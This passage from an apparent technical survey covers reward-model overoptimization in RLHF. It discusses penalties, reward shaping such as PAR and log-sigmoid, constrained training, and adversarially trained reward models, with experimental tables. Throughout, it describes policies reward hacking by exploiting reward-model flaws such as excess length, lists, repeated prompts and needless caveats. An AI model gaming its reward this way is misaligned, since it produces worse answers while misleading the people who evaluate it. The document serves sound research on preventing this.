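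| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO did worse than the baseline in one of the six settings and about the same in another. Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO and wrote their own version, so differences in implementation may explain some of this. AdvPO also took about 45–53% longer per training step than Dr.GRPO, while SignCert-PO took about the same time. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, Dai and colleagues' penalty on unsupported tokens beat every other method in the table, with 78.3%.

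SignCert-PO's largest gain, on Pythia 1B, depends partly on when training stops. The baseline's win rate peaked at 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1%. Perfect early stopping would shrink the 39-point gain to about 6 points. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, since gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty weight was only 0.001. The researchers chose every method's settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

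Most of the improvement came from discounting small advantages, which makes sense because a small score difference is easier to reverse. A simpler version that ignores feature distance reached 54.3% on Pythia 1B, so the features contributed only about 6 of the 39 points of improvement.

### Whether the estimates hold up during training

As Dr.GRPO moved Pythia 1B away from its starting point, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own responses fell toward 50%, the level of chance. Under SignCert-PO, it stayed around 60%. But higher agreement didn't always mean better responses. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, reversing half of the signs in each batch raised average agreement from 65.8% to 71.7% but lowered the win rate from 66.9% to 53.6%.

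Ono and colleagues also tested Δ directly by adding random noise to all of the reward model's weights. Responses with a larger Δ kept their sign more often (rank correlation 0.72), and this correlation stayed stable throughout training. This shows that Δ predicts how often the reward model agrees with slightly altered copies of itself. In a separate test on responses from the starting policy, signs with a larger Δ also agreed more often with the gold model, which is better evidence that they were correct.

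### A bias that the labels reward

None of these estimates should be high for a bias that runs through the training data. Suppose the common direction in the two-feature example represents length, and labelers reward length five times as much as they should. The reward model learns a weight of 1.0 instead of the correct 0.2, so a long response with features (3, 0) scores 3.0 when it should score 0.6. The last-layer penalty is 2 · √(9/100) = 0.6, which lowers the score only to 2.4. If the developer collects 100 times as many comparisons from the same labelers, the weight stays at 1.0 but the penalty falls to 0.06, so the score rises to 2.94.

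SignCert-PO has a similar weakness. It suppressed two exploits in a demonstration with eight possible actions, but the researchers had designed those exploits to have unusual features. In training on Reddit summaries, the responses with the lowest weights differed from the rest mainly in having small advantages, so a response that gains a large advantage from its length would keep most of its weight.

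BNRM favors solutions with few active factors, which offers some protection by discouraging the reward model from relying on length more than the labels require. Duan and colleagues tested this on pairs in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for BNRM. But if labelers consistently overvalue length, a model needs a length factor to predict their choices, and BNRM's pull of factors toward zero has less effect as the dataset grows.

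## Bounding, reshaping and constraining the reward

Developers can also change a reward model's scores before using them to train the policy, without changing the model itself. They are free to do this because preference comparisons contain little information about how much a response is worth. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, which measure how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. If 99% of labelers prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the fitted scores differ by 4.6 points, even if nobody cares much about spelling. The scores are also unbounded, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so a policy can always gain by pushing them higher.

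### Which changes affect the optimal policy

Centering subtracts a baseline from the reward model's score, such as the score of another response to the same prompt. Normalizing also divides by a measure of spread, usually the standard deviation. Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with that limit. Smooth bounding applies a function to the score that gradually flattens toward a limit.

Under a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy reweights each response by exp(r/β). Centering the reward by subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt multiplies all of that prompt's weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized, so the optimum doesn't change. Dividing every reward by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s. If s differs between prompts, as it does in GRPO, each prompt gets its own effective penalty. Clipping and smooth bounding change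 the optimum in ways that no choice of β can reproduce.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses equally often, with scores of 0, 2 and 6, and β = 1. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives each one.

| Change to the scores | Score 0 | Score 2 | Score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% |
| Subtract 3 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% |
| Divide by 2 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
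| Clip at 2 | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Apply the logistic function σ | 24.3% | 35.6% | 40.0% |

Applying a strictly increasing function to the reward never changes the ranking of responses to a prompt. Best-of-n with a single reward model therefore selects the same response with or without smooth bounding. The function's shape matters only when training trades a higher score against something else, such as the KL penalty, scores on other prompts or other rewards.

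### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a particular curve from an explicit goal. They count a response as good if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen baseline response, and they want the policy to sample from the reference policy's good responses. By Bayes' rule, this target is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y). Raising the probability to the power 1/β lets the developer adjust how strongly it counts:

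target ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

Training on a reward u with a KL penalty leads to π_ref · exp(u/β). The two match if u is the logarithm of P(good), which the Bradley–Terry model supplies:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, baseline))

Raising the centered score from 0 to 1 increases the log-sigmoid reward by 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011. The curve is almost straight well below the baseline, so going from −5 to −4 adds 0.99. The policy therefore gains most by improving its worst answers. With β = 1, training on raw scores boosts a response that beats the baseline 99.9% of the time about ten times as much as one that beats it 99% of the time. The log-sigmoid reward reduces that factor to 1.01, which is more sensible because a reward model can hardly distinguish two such responses.

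If the baseline is too low, the reward saturates before the policy has learned much, and if it is too high, nearly all scores fall on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation does nothing. For helpfulness, the baseline was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores, based on 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy. For harmlessness, the baseline came from variations of "I can't answer that."

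A small PaLM 2 policy was trained with PPO against 220-million-parameter reward models, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At every level of KL divergence, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward, whether the judge was a larger T5 reward model or PaLM 2. Policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

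The transformation worked only when it combined centering with the curve. Centering alone made no difference, as the theory predicts. The curve alone did worse than raw scores, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, so the curve flattens at a different level of quality for each prompt.

### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives each response

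σ(r(x, y) − r(x, baseline))

where the baseline is a response from the reference policy, and the program can average this value over several baselines. In their tests, one baseline worked about as well as ten. The log-sigmoid reward has an upper limit but no lower one, whereas PAR always lies between 0 and 1. Going from 0 to 1 adds 0.23, and going from −5 to −4 adds only 0.011, so PAR gives the policy little reason to make a terrible answer slightly less terrible.

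Fu and colleagues argue that the bound matters largely because of PPO's critic, a network that learns to predict the reward from an unfinished response. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable, which leads to erratic policy updates. They prove a limit on the variance of what the critic has to predict, but with their discount factor of 0.999 that limit is a million. The range of the reward is more informative, since any reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

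In their main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy with the fine-tuned model it started from, whose average response length was 899. The win rates below adjust for length.

| Reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
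| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| WARM, five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Scaling by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed here, but a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking in a separate test. The version that failed clips around a running mean, so its limit can rise with the policy's scores.

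The comparison also gave every method a KL penalty weight of 0.005. PAR's rewards span at most one point, so this weight restrains the policy more than it would with raw scores that span ten points. Fu and colleagues found that raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with raw scores too, so part of PAR's lead may come from a stronger effective penalty. The good results of minimum–maximum scaling, which is linear at any given moment, fit this explanation. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried many penalty weights and compared policies at equal KL divergence, which may be why the log-sigmoid reward did better in their experiment.

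In a second pass over the data, win rates declined under WARM and minimum–maximum scaling but stayed high under PAR. Fu and colleagues acknowledge, though, that PAR hardly improves a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that quality stays near its peak for longer, so the developer doesn't need to stop training at exactly the right moment.

They repeated the comparison between PAR and raw scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four base models. With PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under raw scores, while PAR kept the Llama policy's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base was stable under both. GRPO has no critic, so it gives a better test of whether PAR reduces overoptimization itself. With GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate under raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% as proxy reward rose. Its win rate under PAR also fell, but ended near 62%. For Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly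 better than PAR, at about 84% against 81%.

GRPO restores much of the incentive that bounding the reward was meant to remove, because it divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the bounded rewards in its group. In a group of two responses, PAR rewards of 0.982 and 0.993 give advantages of −1 and +1, the same as rewards of 0 and 10 would.

### Flaws inside the bound

A ceiling on the reward removes the extreme scores that make heavy-tailed errors dangerous under a KL penalty, but it doesn't correct errors that give bad answers ordinary high scores. Suppose the reward model scores a useful answer one point above the baseline and an empty answer formatted as a list two points above it. PAR converts these scores to 0.73 and 0.88, so the list still gets the higher reward, as it would under any strictly increasing function.

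PAR's curve also flattens too late, after the reward model has become unreliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8 and then became much less informative. A predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to a centered score of about 1.4, where PAR's slope is still 64% of its maximum, so training continues to push the policy well into the unreliable range.

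### Combining several rewards

Developers often add up separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but a sum of raw scores lets a very high score on one make up for a poor score on another. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, one response beats the baseline 90% of the time on both qualities, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw sums are equal. If the judgments on the two qualities are independent, the sum of log-sigmoid rewards is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in both respects. This probability is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so with β = 1 the first gets 1.8 times the boost of the second.

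In their experiments, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in PPO and in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. It already did better close to the reference policy, where there was little overoptimization to prevent, so some of the advantage must come from the better balance.

The order of normalizing and adding rewards also matters. Suppose GRPO compares two responses on two checks worth one point each, and one response fails both. GRPO adds the points before normalizing, so the better response gets an advantage of 1 whether it passes one check or both. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains an AI judge with a variant called GDPO, which normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. Passing one check then gives an advantage of 1 and passing both gives 2, and a final rescaling of the whole batch preserves this ratio.

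The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that adding reward components also adds opportunities for exploitation. Components can stop tracking quality at different scores, so a single stopping point may not suit them all.

### Proxy points

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "proxy point" for the score at which a component of the reward stops tracking quality. The experiments trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One component, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of a human-written reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold score averaged other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity.

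They first trained policies on one component at a time, with no KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the gold score as a function of both components, and its highest point didn't match the peaks found by training on each component alone.

Holding each component of a reward at the score that works best on its own can overshoot the best combination, as a made-up formula shows. Let quality be a + b − a²/2 − b²/2 − ab/4, where a and b are the two component scores. The last term represents damage that the components do together, for example because both reward the same habit. If b stays at 0, quality peaks at a = 1, and if a stays at 0, it peaks at b = 1. If both can change, quality peaks when each is 0.8.

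The most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each component's average score vᵢ at its proxy point θᵢ. It does this with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that change during training. The policy maximizes

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

and after each policy update the program changes each multiplier:

μᵢ ← μᵢ + step size · (θᵢ − vᵢ)

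A component's multiplier rises while its score is below its proxy point and falls while its score is above it. If the score stays above the proxy point, the multiplier eventually becomes negative, and training then pushes the policy to lower that score. A variant called μ-PPO only requires each component to reach its proxy point, so its multipliers can't become negative.

Both variants ended with higher gold scores than PPO with fixed weights, although PPO's weights were tuned over ten runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. A third variant, which maximized the weighted sum while keeping each component below its proxy point, did less well, probably because its training was less stable. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% hurt ξ-PPO's results, and thresholds from the joint surface worked better than those from the separate peaks.

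Finding a proxy point requires gold scores, so the method still has to locate the peak. To avoid the preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds within a single run. The program holds the policy at one pair of thresholds, measures the gold score there, and uses the Nelder–Mead algorithm to choose the next pair. This saved a lot of computation, but one search stopped at a local peak. They caution that the search was easier because the range of workable thresholds was small, and that the method needs further tests on problems with more components.

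### Why the multipliers are unstable

The policy and the multipliers can oscillate. In a simplified model, a component's score v changes at a rate proportional to the difference between its multiplier and the value that balances the other terms, and the multiplier changes at a rate proportional to θ − v. The score then oscillates around θ forever, like a frictionless pendulum making small swings, and its average over time is exactly θ. The KL term damps the oscillation somewhat, but every overshoot still takes the policy past the proxy point.

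Theoretical guarantees for this type of training, known as primal-dual optimization, often cover only the average of all the policies produced during training, not the final one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that developers can't average the policies of a large model in this way. Merging weights, as WARP does, is a different operation and doesn't carry the same guarantee.

Moskovitz and colleagues controlled the multipliers by passing them through a bounded function and using little momentum in their updates. When Dai and colleagues reimplemented the method with a learned reward model, they found that this function made the multipliers respond so slowly that they stayed high long after the policy had met the constraint. Dai and colleagues instead clipped the multipliers to between −1 and 1.

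*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty of λ · max(0, violation), which is zero when the policy meets the constraint. This prevents the policy and multiplier from oscillating, but the developer must choose λ, and if it is too small, the policy will still gain more reward from violating the constraint than it loses to the penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers and aims for a guarantee that covers the final policy. Optimistic methods of this kind reduce the oscillations by using the latest change in the gradient to predict the next one.

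*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) avoids alternating updates. For fixed multipliers, the best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula. Substituting it leaves a convex function of the multipliers, so ordinary gradient descent can find their best values. In an experiment with two candidate responses per prompt, the goal was to maximize safety while raising the average helpfulness score to at least −0.647. On the training data, helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the minimum, and safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On the test data, helpfulness was −0.629, which met the minimum. The formula is easy to evaluate with only two candidates, but free text requires an approximation. Both scores also come from learned models, so the experiment measures how closely the policy met the constraint, not whether its responses were actually more helpful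 or safer.

### Judging each response separately

Most of these constraints apply to averages. Safe RLHF, for example, maximizes a learned helpfulness reward while keeping the average of a learned harm cost below a threshold, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains. With a threshold of zero, a policy could meet the constraint even if one response in 100 was very harmful, with a cost of 10, as long as the other 99 each had a cost of −0.2.

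*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, instead checks every response. Its method, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), uses a mixture of judges, some of them simple programs and others language models. Each judge checks whether a response violates one requirement, such as that a mathematics answer be correct or that a reply to a harmless question not be a refusal. In the policy-gradient version, a response that passes every judge receives the same kind of reward as in PAR, the predicted probability that it beats a baseline response. A response that fails any judge receives zero. There are no multipliers to tune. Each type of task has its own judges, reward model and training settings, so safety and chat prompts, for example, don't share one weighted sum of rewards.

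Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on five kinds of task, including chat, mathematics and coding, and safety. CGPO scored 7.4% higher than PPO on AlpacaEval 2, 12.5% higher on Arena-Hard (a set of difficult user requests) and 5% higher on the HumanEval coding test. PPO's coding scores dropped sharply partway through training, while CGPO's kept improving. CGPO's judges provide information that a preference model lacks, such as the correct answers to mathematics problems. The results therefore support adding such checks, but don't show that using them as constraints works better than using them to add an ordinary bonus to the reward.

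The zero reward for violations can also be a weak deterrent. On a hard prompt, an acceptable response that scores five points below the baseline earns only 0.007, so training barely favors it over a violation. The judges can stop only the exploits they test for. Xu and colleagues based the constraints on weaknesses they already knew about in each reward model, so a policy that finds a new weakness can pass every judge and keep its full reward.

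## Training reward models that are harder to exploit

Other methods change the reward model itself so that a policy has fewer mistakes to exploit or needs more optimization to reach them, whereas bounds and constraints leave the reward model's mistakes in place.

### Robustness is not accuracy

A reward model is robust to optimization if true quality doesn't fall as a policy optimizes harder against it. Researchers can measure this by the KL divergence or the number of training steps at which gold reward peaks. Accuracy on held-out pairs instead measures how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher in ordinary preference pairs.

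A reward model can be accurate on random pairs of responses and still be easy to exploit, because optimization selects for rare mistakes. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it the highest possible score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1,000 sampling returns a flawed response 63% of the time.

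*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares two reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary one and one trained with a method called InfoRM. On held-out helpfulness pairs, the ordinary model was 74.7% accurate and the InfoRM model 74.4%. When policies were trained against each model with PPO, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's responses to helpfulness prompts in 71.1% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 13.4%.

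### Changing the training data

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to remove the influence of artifacts, which are features of a response unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase. If the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. Ordinary preference data isn't always enough to distinguish this shortcut from real judgment, because both responses in a pair are on topic.

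One method adds training pairs in which one or both responses are off topic. For each prompt, it takes the two original responses and four more from two other randomly chosen prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs, including the original pair. Eight pairs contain an on-topic response and an off-topic one, and the on-topic response is labeled as preferred. The other six contain two off-topic responses and are labeled as ties.

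Suppose bold text appears in 30% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones. In the eight new pairs with a winner, it appears in 20% of both winners and losers, because both groups contain equal numbers of originally preferred and rejected responses. Across all nine pairs with a winner, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 2.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that training on the extra pairs entirely removes the artifact's effect on the predicted preference. But a reward model could fit every label by choosing the on-topic response when there is only one and the bold response when both are on topic. Whether training avoids that rule has to be tested. In one test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, and then to some of the candidates in best-of-n. The reward model trained on the extra pairs (RRM) favored the candidates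 with the phrase less than an ordinary one did.

RRM also benefited more from additional samples. Going from best-of-8 to best-of-64 raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.9% to 40.5% with an ordinary reward model, and from 47.7% to 62.8% with RRM. RRM also chose responses that were about 40% shorter. The tied pairs contributed little, since removing them lowered a DPO policy's win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7%. RRM was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on the reasoning part of RewardBench, scoring 90.6% compared with 94.6%.

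### Searching for bad responses

RRM's off-topic responses are bad in an obvious way. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a second policy to look for bad responses that the reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a comparison model R₂, with scores scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a response's R₁ score is above the reference policy's average for that prompt, the attacking policy receives

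R₁ − λR₂

and otherwise it receives a much lower reward. The weight λ is between 8 and 12.

The attacker's reward is R₁ − λR₂, and a large λ keeps it away from good responses. Suppose one response scores 5 under R₁ and 2 under R₂, and another scores 0.5 and −2. With λ = 1, the attacker prefers the first response, which gives it a reward of 3 rather than 2.5, even though both models rate that response well. With λ = 10, the rewards are −15 for the first and 20.5 for the second, so it prefers the second. In an experiment with a gold model, weighting R₁ and R₂ equally (λ = 1) lowered the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

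The program keeps attacks on which the two models' scores differ by an unusually large amount compared with their differences on the reference policy's responses. It pairs each attack with an above-average response from the reference policy and labels the attack as rejected. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack again. The new pairs don't need human labels, but a good response that R₂ underrates would be wrongly labeled as rejected.

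The attacks also worked on much larger reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs for each model. They preferred the ordinary response while the reward model ranked the attack higher in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B to text without punctuation.

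When Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the new reward models, it kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with a gold model, though, the best gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The method used three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF, and adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

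### Limiting what the features can carry

InfoRM places an information bottleneck between the language model and the reward. The network converts each response into a vector S of random features, with a mean and variance that depend on the response, and calculates the reward from S alone. Ideally, S would contain as much information as possible about which response people prefer and as little as possible about anything else in the text. Training maximizes a quantity that can be computed:

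log σ(r(S_chosen) − r(S_rejected)) − β · [KL(S_chosen ‖ N) + KL(S_rejected ‖ N)]

Here N is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and it is the same for all responses. A feature with mean μ and standard deviation s adds ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²) nats to the penalty. A feature that ignores the text can have μ = 0 and s = 1, which adds nothing. A feature with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction of preferences enough to offset that penalty. The bottleneck therefore discourages the reward model from memorizing details of individual responses. Like an uncertainty penalty, it does not remove a bias that is consistent across the labels.

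The same features supply the outlier statistic mentioned earlier as a signal for stopping training. Let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of the features of the reference policy's responses. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

D² = (S − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (S − m)

If the reference features are normally distributed in k dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. With two features, for example, 99% of reference responses have a D² below 9.2. A response four standard deviations from the mean has a D² of 16, and only about three in 10,000 reference responses have a higher value. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of the policy's responses whose D² exceeds the 99% limit. It stayed low early in PPO training and then rose sharply when the policy began to exploit an ordinary reward model.

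Developers can also subtract a multiple of D from the reward during training. This penalty is called IBL. The table gives the percentage of harmlessness prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the first policy, then the percentage on which it preferred the second.

| Policy | InfoRM vs. ordinary | InfoRM vs. ordinary with KL penalty | InfoRM with IBL vs. ordinary with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 63.6 to 7.6 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
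| Llama3-8B | 69.2 to 6.5 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6 to 9.5 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7 to 5.9 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |

The first column shows InfoRM's large lead over a policy with no penalty. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model removed most of that lead on these prompts and reversed it for two of the four policies. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone beat the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by a wide margin.

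The evidence that outliers are exploits comes from GPT-4, which labeled responses using a list of known problems, such as excessive caution and repetition. The statistic measures how unusual a response is, so it could also flag a response that is better than anything the reference policy writes.

### Preserving the language model's features

A reward model's new output layer starts from random weights, and its early updates can distort features that the network learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the language model's original output layer alongside the new one. Both layers read the same hidden states, the network's internal features, and training minimizes

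(1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

GRM needs only one reward model and no extra data. Its simplest text-generation loss, which trains the network to give the preferred response a high probability, was the most reliable.

With Gemma-2B-it and 40,000 comparisons, GRM raised accuracy over ordinary training from 68.8% to 71.5% on pairs like the training data, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on a separate benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Freezing the pretrained features entirely reduced accuracy to 63.9% and 68.6%, respectively, so the features need to adapt.

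Yang and colleagues also trained proxies on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model. With a 7-billion-parameter proxy and up to 405 samples per prompt, best-of-n raised gold reward by about 1.5 under GRM and 0.5 under an ordinary reward model. In PPO, gold reward fell early under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under GRM.

### Correcting the score

*ODIN* (2024) addresses only length bias. Its reward model has two output layers, one for quality and one for length, and the reward during preference training is the sum of their scores. Extra loss terms train the length score to correlate with word count and the quality score not to. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score. When Liu, Xiong and colleagues compared DPO policies, the policy trained with *ODIN* had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3%, compared with 33.5% for an ordinary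 reward model and 52.5% for RRM. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, it scored 8.39, slightly above RRM's 8.31.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit a finished reward model without retraining it. The score is again the product w·h of the output layer's weights w and the final features h. For each known type of flaw, they collect pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed response to a good one, and average the difference in features. This gives a direction for each flaw. If P projects a vector onto the space spanned by these directions, the edited weights are

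w_new = w − αPw

For example, suppose w is (2, 1) and the first feature is the flawed direction. With α = 1, the weights become (0, 1), so the flaw no longer affects the score. With α = 1.25, they become (−0.5, 1), so the flaw lowers the score. The values of α chosen on development data ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 across the eight reward models tested, so all the edited models penalize the flawed directions. This could reward a policy for moving the opposite way, for instance by adding needless caveats.

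*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages several scores from one reward model. It places an instruction describing the evaluation task before each conversation and averages over six wordings of that instruction. For each wording, it also averages 12 scores computed with random parts of the output layer switched off. With LLaMA3-8B, a single instruction raised accuracy on one dataset from 64.3% to 73.0%, and the full method reached 75.5%. Six wordings take six times as much computation per score. As in an ensemble, averaging can't remove an error that all the scores share.

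### Judges that resemble the reward model

The next table summarizes the optimization tests.

| Method | Policy | Optimizer | How long gains lasted | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B-it | best-of-n, DPO | still growing at n = 64 | AI judges |
| Adv-RM | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RLOO | 2–3 times as many steps as ordinary training | Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1, a 70B Llama-based reward model |
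| InfoRM | four models, 7–8B | PPO | to the end on helpfulness, with a late decline on harmlessness | GPT-4 |
| GRM | Gemma-2B-it | best-of-n, PPO | up to n = 405, or one pass over 20,000 examples | a Mistral-7B gold model |
| ODIN | Gemma-2-9B-it | DPO | final policy only | AI judges |
| PIRA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | PPO | to the end of training | a Qwen2.5-7B gold model, GPT-4o |
| HARVE | none | none | not applicable | prepared pairs of good and flawed responses |

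RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others sampled for the same prompt.

Several of these judges are similar to the reward model they were used to check. GRM's 7-billion-parameter proxy and its gold model both started from Mistral-7B and used the same collection of preference data. PIRA's proxy and gold model are both Qwen2.5 models, although GPT-4o also preferred the PIRA policy.

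Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models. For the Llama-based 70-billion-parameter model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks and DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. For the other two, which are not Llama-based, Llama 405B confirmed 99% and 82%. Shared errors within the Llama family would explain this pattern, though the experiment wasn't designed to test for them.

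### Exploits that nobody listed

Removing one exploit doesn't stop the policy from learning another, but it helps more if the remaining exploits are harder to reach. If an exploit appears in one of every 100 responses from the reference policy, a policy that always uses it must have a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the reference. If the exploit appears in one of every million responses, the minimum is 13.8 nats. Removing the common exploits can therefore delay overoptimization without preventing it, which is consistent with Adv-RM's longer runs and nearly unchanged peak.

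HARVE's benchmark shows that a reward model can be much worse at detecting some flaws than others. It pairs good responses with flawed ones, covering 13 types of flaw, and lawyers helped write many of the pairs. A 3-billion-parameter GRM chose the good response in 74% of all pairs, but in only 21% of those where the flawed response left out necessary caveats. GRM's training is meant to help with unfamiliar responses in general, so it failed on the kind of case it was designed for.

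Editing with HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by more than 20 percentage points on average. On the other flaws, the average gain was about one point, and three of the eight models got slightly worse. After the edit, a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model still chose correctly in only 55% of pairs where the flawed response answered a different question. A policy could learn to exploit this weakness, but Liu, Bo and colleagues report results on fixed pairs, so their results can't show whether it would.

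Testing for this requires an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker can respond to the defense. Bukharin and colleagues trained a new attacker against each improved reward model. The attack succeeded less often after each round and no longer worked after two rounds.

This is stronger evidence than a fixed test set provides, but the attacker always used the same strategy. It received a high reward only when R₂ gave a response a low score, so its training did not reward finding flawed responses that both models overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues found such a shared bias in reward models from different pretraining runs, which all favored lists. To find this bias, the attacker would need a comparison judge without it, such as people who check the content of the responses.

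## Retraining the reward model on new policy outputs

The most direct way to reduce distribution shift is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. The new labels correct the errors the policy is exploiting now, but they contain little information about errors it hasn't reached yet.

Suppose a reward model gives all responses the same score, except that it overrates two kinds of flawed response by four points. The reference policy produces the first flaw once in 100 responses and the second once in 10,000. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces the first flaw 96% of the time and the second only 1% of the time, so new labels mostly concern the first. If retraining corrects only that error and the developer trains again from the reference policy, the second flaw appears in 23% of responses, which is often enough for the next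 batch of labels to correct it.

The new comparisons also need to include pairs in which only one response has the flaw. When both responses come from the first trained policy, both have the first flaw in 92% of pairs, and a choice between them can't show that the flaw is bad. Pairing new outputs with older ones avoids this problem.

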